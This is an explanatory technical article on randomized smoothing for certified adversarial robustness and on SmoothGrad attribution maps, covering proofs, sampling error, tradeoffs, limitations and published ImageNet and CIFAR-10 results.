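# Averaging over random perturbations: when it makes explanations stable and predictions provably robust, and when it hides instability

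## Averages, worst cases and guarantees: the background

Machine learning techniques that average over random perturbations run a model on many randomly altered copies of an input, rather than once on the original, and then average the outputs or take a majority vote. People use them to make a model's predictions harder to overturn by tampering with the input, and to make explanations of those predictions less erratic. Some of these techniques come with a mathematical proof that the result stays the same under every small change of a stated kind, while others are supported only by the observation that the averaged result looks steadier.

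### Classifiers, scores and explanations

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as a photograph to "cat" or "dog". Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are long formulas with constants that a training procedure has adjusted using many labelled examples. The network takes a photograph as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. It computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. If the top two scores are nearly equal, a slight change in the input can reverse their order and change the answer.

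The scores can also help explain an answer. For a function of a single number, the slope is the rate at which the output rises as the input grows. An image classifier's score has one slope for each pixel value, and the list of all these slopes is the gradient. As Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe in *SmoothGrad*, a large slope means that a tiny change to the pixel would make a large difference to the score, so one can draw the slopes as a picture and look for the bright regions. Such a picture is an attribution map, which gives a score for how much each input feature (a pixel, a patch, a word) mattered to the output. Some other methods measure a feature's effect against a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image. Whatever the method, an explanation is useful to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model in use computes, and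 even a convincing map can be unfaithful.

Raw gradient maps tend to look like static. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. They took one photograph, moved it gradually towards a slightly noisy copy that people could not distinguish from the original, and plotted the gradient values for a single pixel along the way. These values changed a great deal, even though the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. They also acknowledged that the static might accurately reflect how the network decides, in which case averaging would remove real information about those decisions.

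### Random changes and chosen changes

A perturbation is any change to the input. Random perturbations come from a stated distribution. They are most often Gaussian noise, which shifts each number in the input by an independent amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An adversarial perturbation is chosen to do the most damage, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates demonstrations of adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such examples for neural networks. In images, the change is often too small for a person to notice.

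The size of a change can be measured by its ℓ2 norm or its ℓ0 norm. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each entry. The ℓ0 norm is the number of entries that changed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives an example for photographs whose brightness runs from 0 to 255, with lengths measured in units of that full range. An ℓ2 length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. These changes have about the same ℓ2 norm, but their ℓ0 norms range from 1 to 1,000 when counted in pixels. The ℓ2 norm is suited to faint changes spread over a whole image, while the ℓ0 norm is suited to changes that replace a few words or pixels.

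Random and adversarial perturbations of the same length have very different effects, and the gap widens with the number of entries in the input. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) quantified the gap in *Robustness of classifiers*. When the classifier's decision boundary near an input is almost flat, an attacker can move the input straight towards it. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random perturbation's length points that way, so random noise has to be about √d times longer to reach the boundary. For the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, √d is about 400. The result requires a boundary with little curvature, and the networks they tested behaved as though they had one. An attacker who can choose freely only within a random 1 percent of the dimensions still needs a change just ten times the worst-case length, approximately. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp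 and Gaussian noise* (2018) extended the analysis to other noise distributions and again found a gap of orders of magnitude.

A good record under random noise is therefore weak evidence of how a network will perform under attack. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same networks under both conditions on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The random noise moved each pixel value by up to 0.03, and the attacks came from AutoAttack, a standard suite.

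| How the network was trained | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct answers that survive random noise | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
| Training on randomly noisy images | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

All three networks would look nearly flawless to an evaluator who saw only the column for random noise. Training against attacks improved both the average and the worst case but lowered ordinary accuracy by eleven points. Training on random noise did not measurably improve the worst case.

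The average is still useful, as long as no one reads it as a statement about the worst case. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, distinguishes whether an adversarial example exists near an input from how likely a random change is to produce one, and argues that this probability is more useful where nobody is attacking. For example, a camera on a rainy road is exposed to noise, and its designers may accept a small failure rate. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, use that probability as their training target and deliberately give the most extreme adversarial examples less weight.

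### Base model, smoothed model and certificate

The base model is the original model, run once on the unaltered input. The smoothed model is a new function that returns the average, or the majority vote, of the base model's outputs over random alterations of the input. The two models have the same parameters but can return different answers to the same input.

A certificate is a proof that a stated output stays the same for every perturbation in a stated set, and the certified radius is the size of the largest perturbation it covers. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) describe certification as a yes-or-no decision. "Yes" means that no input within the given distance would change the prediction, while "no" means only that the method could not prove this, so the prediction may still be stable. A certificate differs from a failed attack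 because, as *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out, a search that finds no adversarial examples gives no indication of whether a later search will succeed.

Random noise can be used to certify a classifier's predictions against worst-case changes to the input. Cohen and colleagues proved that when a classifier votes over copies of an input with Gaussian noise added, no change to the input within a certain ℓ2 distance can alter its answer. That distance depends on the noise level σ and on how lopsided the vote is. The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, which is the classifier that takes the vote.

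### A worked example

A function of one variable is enough to show how these things come apart:

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x)

The first term is a straight line. The second is a ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.01, too little to see on an ordinary plot. But the ripple is fast, with a full cycle every 0.0063 units of x, so it has a large effect on the slope:

f′(x) = 1 + 10·cos(1000x)

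The slope swings between −9 and 11, and shifting x by 0.0031, half a cycle, can take it from one extreme to the other. Smilkov and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their network, where the gradient changed wildly while the output barely changed.

Now average over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.003. Inside the cosine the noise grows by a factor of 1,000, so its standard deviation is 3 radians, about half a cycle, and peaks and troughs nearly cancel. In general, averaging cos(kx) over Gaussian noise multiplies it by exp(−k²σ²/2). Here that factor is exp(−4.5), or about 0.011, and the smoothed slope is

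1 + 0.11·cos(1000x)

which stays between 0.89 and 1.11 at every x.

Smoothing leaves the base function unchanged. At x = 0.00314 its slope is −9, and raising x by 0.001 lowers f by about 0.0074. The smoothed function rises by about 0.0009 over the same step, so its slope predicts the wrong direction for the base function. Over a step of 0.1 the smoothed slope is a decent guide, because the ripple can alter the rise by at most 0.02. Averaging therefore gives the right slope for steps much longer than the ripple, but a misleading one for steps of about the ripple's own length.

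Nobody can compute the average exactly for a neural network, so in practice one averages over a finite number of noisy copies. The gap between that figure and the true expected value is the sampling error. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) uses separate symbols for the SmoothGrad map as an expectation and the map computed from a sample. In the example, the individual slopes have a standard deviation of about 7, so an average of 50 draws has a standard error of about 1. That is nine times the 0.11 by which the smoothed slope varies, and roughly one estimate in six comes out negative although the true value is near 1. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so 5,000 draws bring it to 0.1 and 500,000 to 0.01. Fifty is a realistic number, since Smilkov and colleagues saw little visible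 change in their maps beyond it, but a map can stop changing visibly while some of its values are still inaccurate.

Three statements that people often run together have different truth values here.

The statement "the average over random changes is good" is true because the mean slope is close to 1 around every x. But the mean hides that about 47 percent of the individual draws have a negative slope.

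If harm means a change of sign, no allowed change can harm the smoothed slope, because it never falls below 0.89. But an allowed shift of 0.0031 can take the base slope from 11 to −9.

Increasing the number of draws from 50 to 500,000 brings the estimate close to the true average, but has no bearing on whether the average was the right thing to compute.

### Four questions

One can judge any method of this kind by asking what its guarantee covers, which changes it protects against, with what confidence it holds, and what drawbacks the method has.

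It is easy to mistake which model a guarantee covers, because the base and smoothed models usually go by the same name. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) states that its method certifies the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. Suppose an overseer, meaning whoever has to decide whether a model is fit for use, receives a certificate for the smoothed model, but the product runs the base model once per input to save money. The certificate then does not apply to the product. Similarly, a map of the smoothed model's gradient may be faithful to that model and wrong about the one that makes the decisions. The overseer should also check which property was proved. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note that a certificate covers an answer's stability, not its correctness. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same class with a constant 75 percent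 of the vote, which earns a certificate everywhere but is useless. An input that an attacker has already altered can also earn a certificate for the wrong class. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guaranteed" will lead users to drop other precautions, and that seems a fair worry.

The set of changes is usually a ball in some norm, but real tampering can fall outside it. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computed an optimal faint change. A small ℓ2 ball excludes most such edits. Other methods randomly mask pixels or delete words instead of adding noise. Their key setting is the retention rate, the share of features or words kept, and the natural measure of an attack is the number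 of entries it alters.

A certificate holds only with a certain confidence because the vote is a sample. Cohen and colleagues set their procedure so that, for each input, it has at most a 0.1 percent chance of returning a radius within which the smoothed model is not stable. When the vote is too close to support a certificate, the procedure abstains and returns no answer. Zargarbashi and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that takes less computation. Over many future inputs, on average no more than a chosen fraction, 5 percent in their main example, will be approved with a prediction that an attacker has flipped. This guarantee doesn't cover any particular input or class, so the errors could all fall in one group of users while the overall rate stays within the limit.

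The main drawback is computing time. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify an ImageNet photograph, which took 110 seconds on their graphics card. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare against 2,000 runs and consider even that too much computation for many deployed systems. Their own test needs a single run for the certification step, but it approves 56 percent of images, while the full method certifies 70 percent. NIST also lists reduced accuracy among the method's limitations, because a model that has to recognise images through heavy noise makes more mistakes on clean ones.

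## An image classifier that takes a vote over Gaussian noise

The proof behind noise-voting classifiers grew out of research on privacy. Differential privacy adds enough random noise to published statistics that altering one person's record barely changes the probability of any published result. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2019), Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues applied the same mathematics to pixels. If a classifier sees a photograph only through noise, a small change to the photograph barely changes the probability of each answer, so an answer that is clearly the most probable stays the most probable. They used this method to train the first ImageNet classifier with a proof of robustness. Li and colleagues then proved a larger radius, meaning that the prediction was guaranteed to survive larger changes to the image, using Rényi divergence,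 a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Cohen and colleagues improved on both results in 2019 by proving the largest radius that the vote alone can justify, and named the method randomized smoothing.

The choice of proof makes a large practical difference. Cullen and colleagues list the same three routes to a certificate and judge the last to perform best. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for two CIFAR-10 classifiers, each right about 81 percent of the time. At a radius of 0.05, the smoothing proof certifies correct answers for 75.75 percent of images, and the differential-privacy proof for 51.65 percent.

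### How the vote becomes a radius

Call the base model f. It takes an image x and returns a class. The smoothed model g returns the class that f is most likely to return after Gaussian noise ε, with standard deviation σ, has shifted every pixel value:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c)

Let pA be the probability of the winning class and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every image closer to x, in ℓ2 norm, than

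R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since 90 percent of draws fall below 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With only two classes, pB equals 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

When σ = 0.5, a class that wins 90 percent of the votes against a single rival has a certified radius of 0.64. If the other 10 percent is instead spread over several classes, with only 5 percent going to the runner-up, the radius rises to 0.73. Against a single rival, winning 99 percent gives a radius of 1.16, and an even split gives zero. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 5 levels out of 255 in each of 1,000 pixel values.

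The noise is far longer than any change it protects against. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the radius of 0.64. Very little of the noise lies along any one direction, which is also why a classifier can tolerate random noise much longer than the shortest successful attack.

### Why the radius is correct

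Suppose there are two classes, "cat" and "dog", and f classifies the image x as "cat" with probability pA under noise. An attacker then adds a change δ of length r to x. The proof can use no information about f except pA, so it must cover the classifier with that pA whose probability of "cat" under noise falls lowest after the attack.

Start with the two clouds of noisy images, one centred on x and one on x + δ. For any image z, let t be how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. Dividing one bell-curve density by the other gives

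(density of z around x + δ) / (density of z around x) = exp((rt − r²/2)/σ²)

Every other direction cancels. The ratio depends only on t and rises with it.

The worst f outputs "cat" on a set of images that has probability pA around x and as little probability as possible around x + δ. This set consists of the images with the lowest ratio, which are those with the lowest t, up to the cut-off where their total probability around x reaches pA. Around x, t follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the cut-off is t = σΦ⁻¹(pA). The set is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which makes the worst base classifier linear.

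No other set with probability pA around x gives "cat" a lower vote around x + δ. Any rival set leaves out some images inside the cut-off and includes some beyond it, and these two groups are equally probable around x. But every image beyond the cut-off has a higher ratio than every image inside it, so the included group is at least as probable around x + δ as the omitted one. Statisticians call this argument the Neyman–Pearson lemma and use it to find the best test for telling two distributions apart.

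Around x + δ, t has mean r instead of 0. The "cat" vote of the worst classifier is therefore

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

This exceeds one half exactly when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which proves the two-class case. With more classes, the same argument shows that any other class's vote share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The winner's lower bound equals the runner-up's upper bound at r = R.

The proof also shows why nobody can enlarge the radius without learning more about f. The linear classifier in the argument is a possible base model with exactly the observed vote, and a change just longer than R flips its answer. Any formula that gave a larger radius from pA and pB alone would therefore be wrong for that model.

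For a particular network, the certified radius may still be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case with a single input number and σ = 1. In one version, the base model returns class B between −0.61 and 0.61 and class A everywhere else. At zero, 54 percent of the noisy votes go to A, so the formula gives a radius of 0.1. Moving away from zero only adds votes for A, so the smoothed model returns A for every input and its true radius is infinite. Real networks are less extreme. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they could change its answer for 17 percent of the certified images within 1.5 times the certified radius, and for 53 percent within twice the radius.

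### The same result as a limit on slope

Write s(x) = Φ⁻¹(p(x)), where p(x) is the smoothed probability of some class. The proof showed that a change of length r can lower s by at most r/σ. Starting at x + δ and moving back to x shows that it can raise s by at most r/σ too. So

|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ r/σ

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz, here with constant 1/σ, because its output never changes by more than 1/σ times the length of the change in its input. Cohen and colleagues credit the general form to two other groups working in 2019, one led by Levine and one by Salman. The general form holds for any score between 0 and 1 averaged over Gaussian noise, not only for votes. The certified radius follows from the Lipschitz bound, because the winner's s starts above the runner-up's by Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), and a change of length r can close that gap by at most 2r/σ.

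In this form, the result limits how far a score can move and also shows whether the winner can change. Zargarbashi and colleagues state it as lower and upper limits on the smoothed score. With σ = 0.5, a smoothed score of 0.9 must stay between 0.75 and 0.97 after any change of length 0.3. The result also applies to decisions that do not depend on a majority. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies safety filters that block an input when its smoothed "unsafe" score exceeds a threshold τ. The radius for a blocked input is σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). With σ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, an input still has a radius of 0.64 when only half of its noisy copies are flagged. However, the low threshold makes the filter block more harmless inputs. Certificates for attribution maps also rely on limits on slope.

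### Counting votes, and declining to answer

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in two rounds. The first round runs f on 100 noisy copies and picks the most frequent class. The second runs f on 100,000 fresh copies and counts the votes for that class. Reusing the first copies would tend to overestimate pA, because the class was chosen for doing well on them. The procedure uses the second count to compute a lower limit on pA that holds with 99.9 percent confidence. It cautiously assigns all the remaining probability to a single rival class and puts both numbers into the formula. If the lower limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

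With 90,000 votes out of 100,000 and σ = 0.5, the lower limit is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the share is the same but the limit falls to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.56.

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If the true share were p, the chance of n unanimous votes would be pⁿ. The lower bound on the share at 99.9 percent confidence is therefore the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.001. For 100,000 votes, that bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ.

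| Noisy copies, all voting the same way | Largest radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues round the figure for 100,000 votes to 4σ, but a full 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes. The ceiling applies even to a base model that returns the same class for every input. It also explains why certified accuracy in published results declines gradually as the radius grows and then drops to zero at one point. The number of votes causes that drop, not any weakness in the classifier at that distance.

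The 0.1 percent chance of error applies to each image separately, so the guarantee allows an average of up to 50 false certificates in a run over 50,000 images.

Predicting an image's class without computing a radius takes fewer noisy copies. A second procedure classifies these copies and returns the most common class if a statistical test shows that its lead over the runner-up is unlikely to be due to chance. Otherwise it abstains. With 100 copies of an ImageNet photograph, this took 0.15 seconds. The procedure abstained on 12 percent of photographs with 100 copies, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000.

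An attacker can cause these abstentions with changes inside the certified radius. For an image with pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64. A change of length 0.6 is within it, but in the worst case lowers the vote to 53 percent. With two classes and 100 copies, the test requires at least 67 votes, so the procedure would abstain more than 99 percent of the time, even though the exact smoothed model's answer has not changed. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest certifying a margin. A user who wants the true vote to stay above 60 percent can apply the threshold formula, which here gives a radius of 0.51.

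### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

The theorem holds for any base model, but it is useful only if the base model can recognise images through heavy noise. A network trained only on clean photographs usually cannot. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that with σ = 0.5 the standard procedure returned the right class for 0.4 percent of ImageNet photographs when the network was trained without noise, and for 56.5 percent when it was trained with noise. Lecuyer's group and Cohen's trained their networks on noisy images for this reason.

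Later researchers put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The best denoisers are diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base model in the theorem. But the denoiser's mistakes give the classifier images unlike those it learned from. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that made these mistakes especially harmful and trained the classifier on the resulting images. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to give matching internal representations to versions of the same image with different amounts of noise, so it needs no separate denoiser.

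Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. On ImageNet, where random guessing among 1,000 classes is right 0.1 percent of the time, certified accuracy has risen as follows.

| Work | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Test images | Noisy copies each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
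| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% | 500 | 100,000 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – | 500 | 100,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% | 100 | 10,000 |

The last row has the highest figures, but they come from only 100 photographs. Sampling error alone gives its 74 percent a range of roughly 65 to 82 percent. Both newer systems also use larger networks and more elaborate training than the 2019 classifier, but the same theorem.

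No single classifier achieves every figure in a row, because each figure comes from the noise level that does best at that radius. A system in use has to settle on one level. The 2019 classifier that certified 12 percent at radius 3 was right about only 44 percent of unaltered photographs, compared with 67 percent for the classifier used for the radius 0.5 figure. The original 2019 table also appears to contain an error. It lists σ = 0.5 as the best setting for radius 2, but 100,000 votes at that noise level cannot certify anything beyond 1.91, so the 19 percent probably belongs to σ = 1.

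In 2026, Lin and colleagues reported 58.2 percent at radius 0.5 for a network that had not been trained on noise. That figure has a weaker basis because of the computation that sampling requires.

### What the certificate leaves out

The smoothed model can have a valid certificate for a different class from the one the base model returns at the same input. In the one-number example, the base model returns B at zero, but the smoothed model has a certificate for A there.

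A certificate also does not show that the predicted label is correct. Even a constant classifier earns certificates, so *Revisiting Certified Defense* recommends reading certified accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy. On a labelled test set, certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. For a new photograph, the user receives only a class and a radius, with no true label to check the class against.

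Some very mild changes to an image fall outside the ℓ2 ball. Brightening every value in an ImageNet photograph by one level out of 255 produces a change of length 1.52, which exceeds the certified radius of most photographs in the 2019 experiments. The smoothed model may well keep its answer after such a change, or after a small rotation or shift of the image, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

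When a model takes text as well as images, the certified verdict can also be wrong because of errors in judging the model's responses. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) add noise to copies of the image, let the model respond to each copy, and have a second model judge each response as harmful or harmless. The majority verdict then has a certified radius for changes to the image, provided that the text of the request stays fixed. They also argue that a judge with an error rate below one half does not damage the certificate, but this argument depends on equal error rates in both directions. Suppose the judge labels 20 percent of harmful responses as harmless and never makes the opposite mistake. If 40 percent of responses are truly harmless, 52 percent will be labelled harmless, and the majority verdict will be a stable "harmless" even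 though most responses are harmful.

Certifying text and image separately does not close the gap. A change to the text might lower a vote from 90 to 60 percent, and a change to the image might do the same. Either change alone leaves the answer the same, but both together may change it. Delattre and colleagues prove that separate certificates do not combine in general. Their method adds noise to both parts at once and solves a single worst-case problem for the pair.

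### Accuracy lost, and who loses it

More noise allows larger radii but obscures more of the image. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10. They used 10,000 noisy copies of each image and passed them through a diffusion denoiser, then a single pre-trained classifier.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
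| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| σ chosen for each image | 68.3% | 41.3% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |

The last row shows the remedy proposed by Sun and colleagues, which chooses σ separately for each image because some images tolerate more noise than others. If this is done carelessly, an attacker's change to the image could also alter the choice of σ, which breaks the proof. They therefore choose σ with a second smoothed classifier, which has its own certified radius. The final answer is safe within the smaller of the two radii, and the two chances of error add up. They also checked the proofs by computer, using the proof language Lean.

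The mathematics is sound, but the gain is modest. With the same classifier, a fixed σ of 0.5 does better than the adaptive method at each of the first four radii in the table. The fixed setting falls to zero at radius 2 because 10,000 votes are too few to certify a radius beyond 1.6 at that noise level. Further training raises the adaptive method to 70.5 percent at radius 0 and 45.3 percent at radius 0.5, still below the fixed setting. The adaptive method certifies some images at every radius in the table with a single system, but it takes 60 percent more computing time.

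The loss of accuracy can be greater for some classes than for others. In the one-number example, the base model assigns class B to a strip 1.2 units wide. Smoothing with σ = 1 eliminates class B, because a strip survives only if its half-width exceeds 0.67σ. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra et al., 2021) proves more generally that smoothing shrinks decision regions and so makes accuracy differ between classes. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists this among the known effects of the method. The 2021 paper also shows that training on noisy images does not always teach the network to draw wider regions. Average certified accuracy hides the differences between classes, so an overseer should ask for the figure for each class.

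### Small changes to every pixel

Much of the research on attacks measures a change by its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single entry. An attacker with an ℓ∞ allowance of 4 levels out of 255 may alter each of the photograph's 150,528 values by up to 4 levels. The ℓ2 length of such a change can reach 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1. Certifying that radius with 100,000 unanimous votes would require noise with σ = 1.6, which is more than the full range from black to white. Conversely, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees protection only against ℓ∞ changes of up to a third of one brightness level.

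Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms, but the results for ℓ∞ were discouraging. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved that if noise protects every possible base model, its typical size in almost every pixel must grow with √d, where d is the number of values in the image. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) found a matching limit for noise that is independent across pixels. At a fixed noise level, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ change shrinks as 1/√d. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) showed that this limitation applies to all methods that use only how often the base model predicts each class under noise.

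The first reply is that larger images can tolerate more noise. Going from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels turns each pixel into a block of 16, and averaging over the block cuts the noise to a quarter. Smoothing can therefore use four times the σ and certify four times the ℓ2 radius. Since √d also grows fourfold, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The second reply is that the theorems apply to methods that use only the base model's votes. A method that used the model's internal structure could do better, but smoothing worked on large networks because it didn't depend on that structure.

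### Rounding errors

The proof treats pixel values and noise as exact real numbers, but computers round. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) shows that rounding can produce false certificates. When a computer adds noise to a number, the last digits of the rounded sum can contain information about the original number. A base model that uses those digits can distinguish noisy copies of x from noisy copies of x + δ, even though the two bell curves overlap almost completely. In the paper's example, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point with an adversarial example 0.8 away. Voráček and Hein also produced false certificates for CIFAR-10.

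Their repair places the image values and the noise on a common grid, so that the additions are exact. It runs at nearly the same speed and gives the same radii for the ordinary classifiers they tested. Only a contrived base model is likely to trigger the flaw, and there is little reason to think that ordinary training would produce one. But the theorem is appealing because it requires no trust in the base model, so an auditor who receives a model from an untrusted supplier should insist on the repaired version.

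### The number of model runs

*RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set takes more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. Denoisers can add to this time. Lei and colleagues timed one diffusion-based method at 52 minutes for a single photograph with 10,000 noisy copies, while the faster version of their own network took 6 seconds.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer noisy copies. Seferis and colleagues argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer are enough, with little loss, but the loss depends on the vote. Going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 2.46σ, which matters a great deal for images with nearly unanimous votes and much less for those with a 90 percent majority.

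Other methods predict the votes instead of collecting them. *RRISE* describes a second network that predicts the distribution of votes, and a single round of calibration turns its predictions into radii that are valid with high probability. Lin and colleagues draw no noisy images at all. They approximate the network near x with a linear function, estimate how noise would spread its scores, and sample votes from a simple distribution fitted to that spread. This cuts the time for an ImageNet photograph from 123.5 seconds to 10.8 seconds.

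The confidence limit in that last method covers the fitted distribution. It would apply to the smoothed model only if the approximation error had a known bound, but the paper's theorem on that error contains an unspecified constant and does not cover the straight-line step. In the paper's own results with σ = 0.5, actual noisy votes supported the right class for 0.4 percent of ImageNet photographs when the network had been trained without noise. The approximation, also applied to a network trained without noise, certified 67 percent at radius 0. If the two figures describe the same network, most of those certificates are for answers that the smoothed model does not give.

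Another way to avoid sampling is to build a network with a known limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how to constrain each layer so that the whole network is Lipschitz, meaning that it has such a limit. A single run then gives both the answer and its radius with no sampling error, and the certificate covers the same network that makes the decision. The constraint has made it hard to reach good accuracy on large image datasets. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to networks with billions of parameters. Its ImageNet experiments use a radius of 0.14, which is usual for this approach, and a radius of 1, which is common in work on smoothing, with a separately trained model for each.

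## SmoothGrad: gradients averaged over noise

Unlike a noise-voting classifier, which predicts from noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad uses the noisy copies only for the explanation. The network still classifies the original image in a single run. Much of the debate about SmoothGrad concerns how much this mismatch between prediction and explanation matters.

### The method and its usual settings

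To explain a score f at an image x, SmoothGrad draws n noisy copies of x, computes the gradient of f at each copy and averages the results:

M(x) = (1/n)(∇f(x + ε₁) + … + ∇f(x + εₙ))

Smilkov and colleagues linked the fluctuating gradients to ReLU units, which most image networks use. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged, so a network of these units is piecewise linear. Its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders, and ordinary training does nothing to keep the jumps small.

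"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends averaging about 50 noisy copies, with the noise's standard deviation σ set to 10 to 20 percent of the range from the image's darkest to brightest value. The researchers chose both settings by eye, since nobody knows the correct map for a photograph. In 200 randomly chosen images, SmoothGrad highlighted the object more consistently than the raw gradient did, although the best noise level varied between images. For ImageNet, they drew the absolute value of each gradient entry. They also capped the top 1 percent of values, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

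Computing fifty gradients takes fifty times as much computation as computing one, but still far less than the 100,000 runs used for a certificate. The noise is substantial, however. With brightness from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.15, the noise added to an ImageNet photograph has a typical length of 58.

### The gradient of the smoothed score

Let f_σ(x) be the smoothed score, the expected value of f(x + ε). A small step in x moves every noisy copy by the same step, so the change in f_σ is the average of the changes in f. Therefore

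∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

The right-hand side is the SmoothGrad map with unlimited draws. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states this identity as its first proposition. It holds for ReLU networks because their outputs are continuous, even though their gradients can jump. It fails for a base model that returns only a class label. That output is flat except where it jumps, so nearly every noisy copy has a gradient of zero, even where the share of votes for a class changes quickly with the input.

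The map is therefore exactly faithful to the smoothed model, but faithful to the base model only as far as the two models' gradients agree. Those gradients can differ even when the models' scores are similar, as in the earlier example of a line with a fast ripple.

If the base gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, the smoothed gradient differs from it by at most Mσ√d, because a noisy copy lies about σ√d away from x. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, prove a bound of this form. For an ImageNet photograph √d is 388, so the bound is useful only if the gradient changes very slowly. A ReLU network's gradient jumps, so it has no finite M.

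An overseer can check, with almost no extra computation, whether the smoothed model predicts the same class as the deployed model. Computing the gradients already requires running the network on each noisy copy of the input, and those runs also give the predicted class for each copy. A network trained without noise may misclassify most of the copies, in which case the map describes a smoothed model that predicts a different class from the deployed model.

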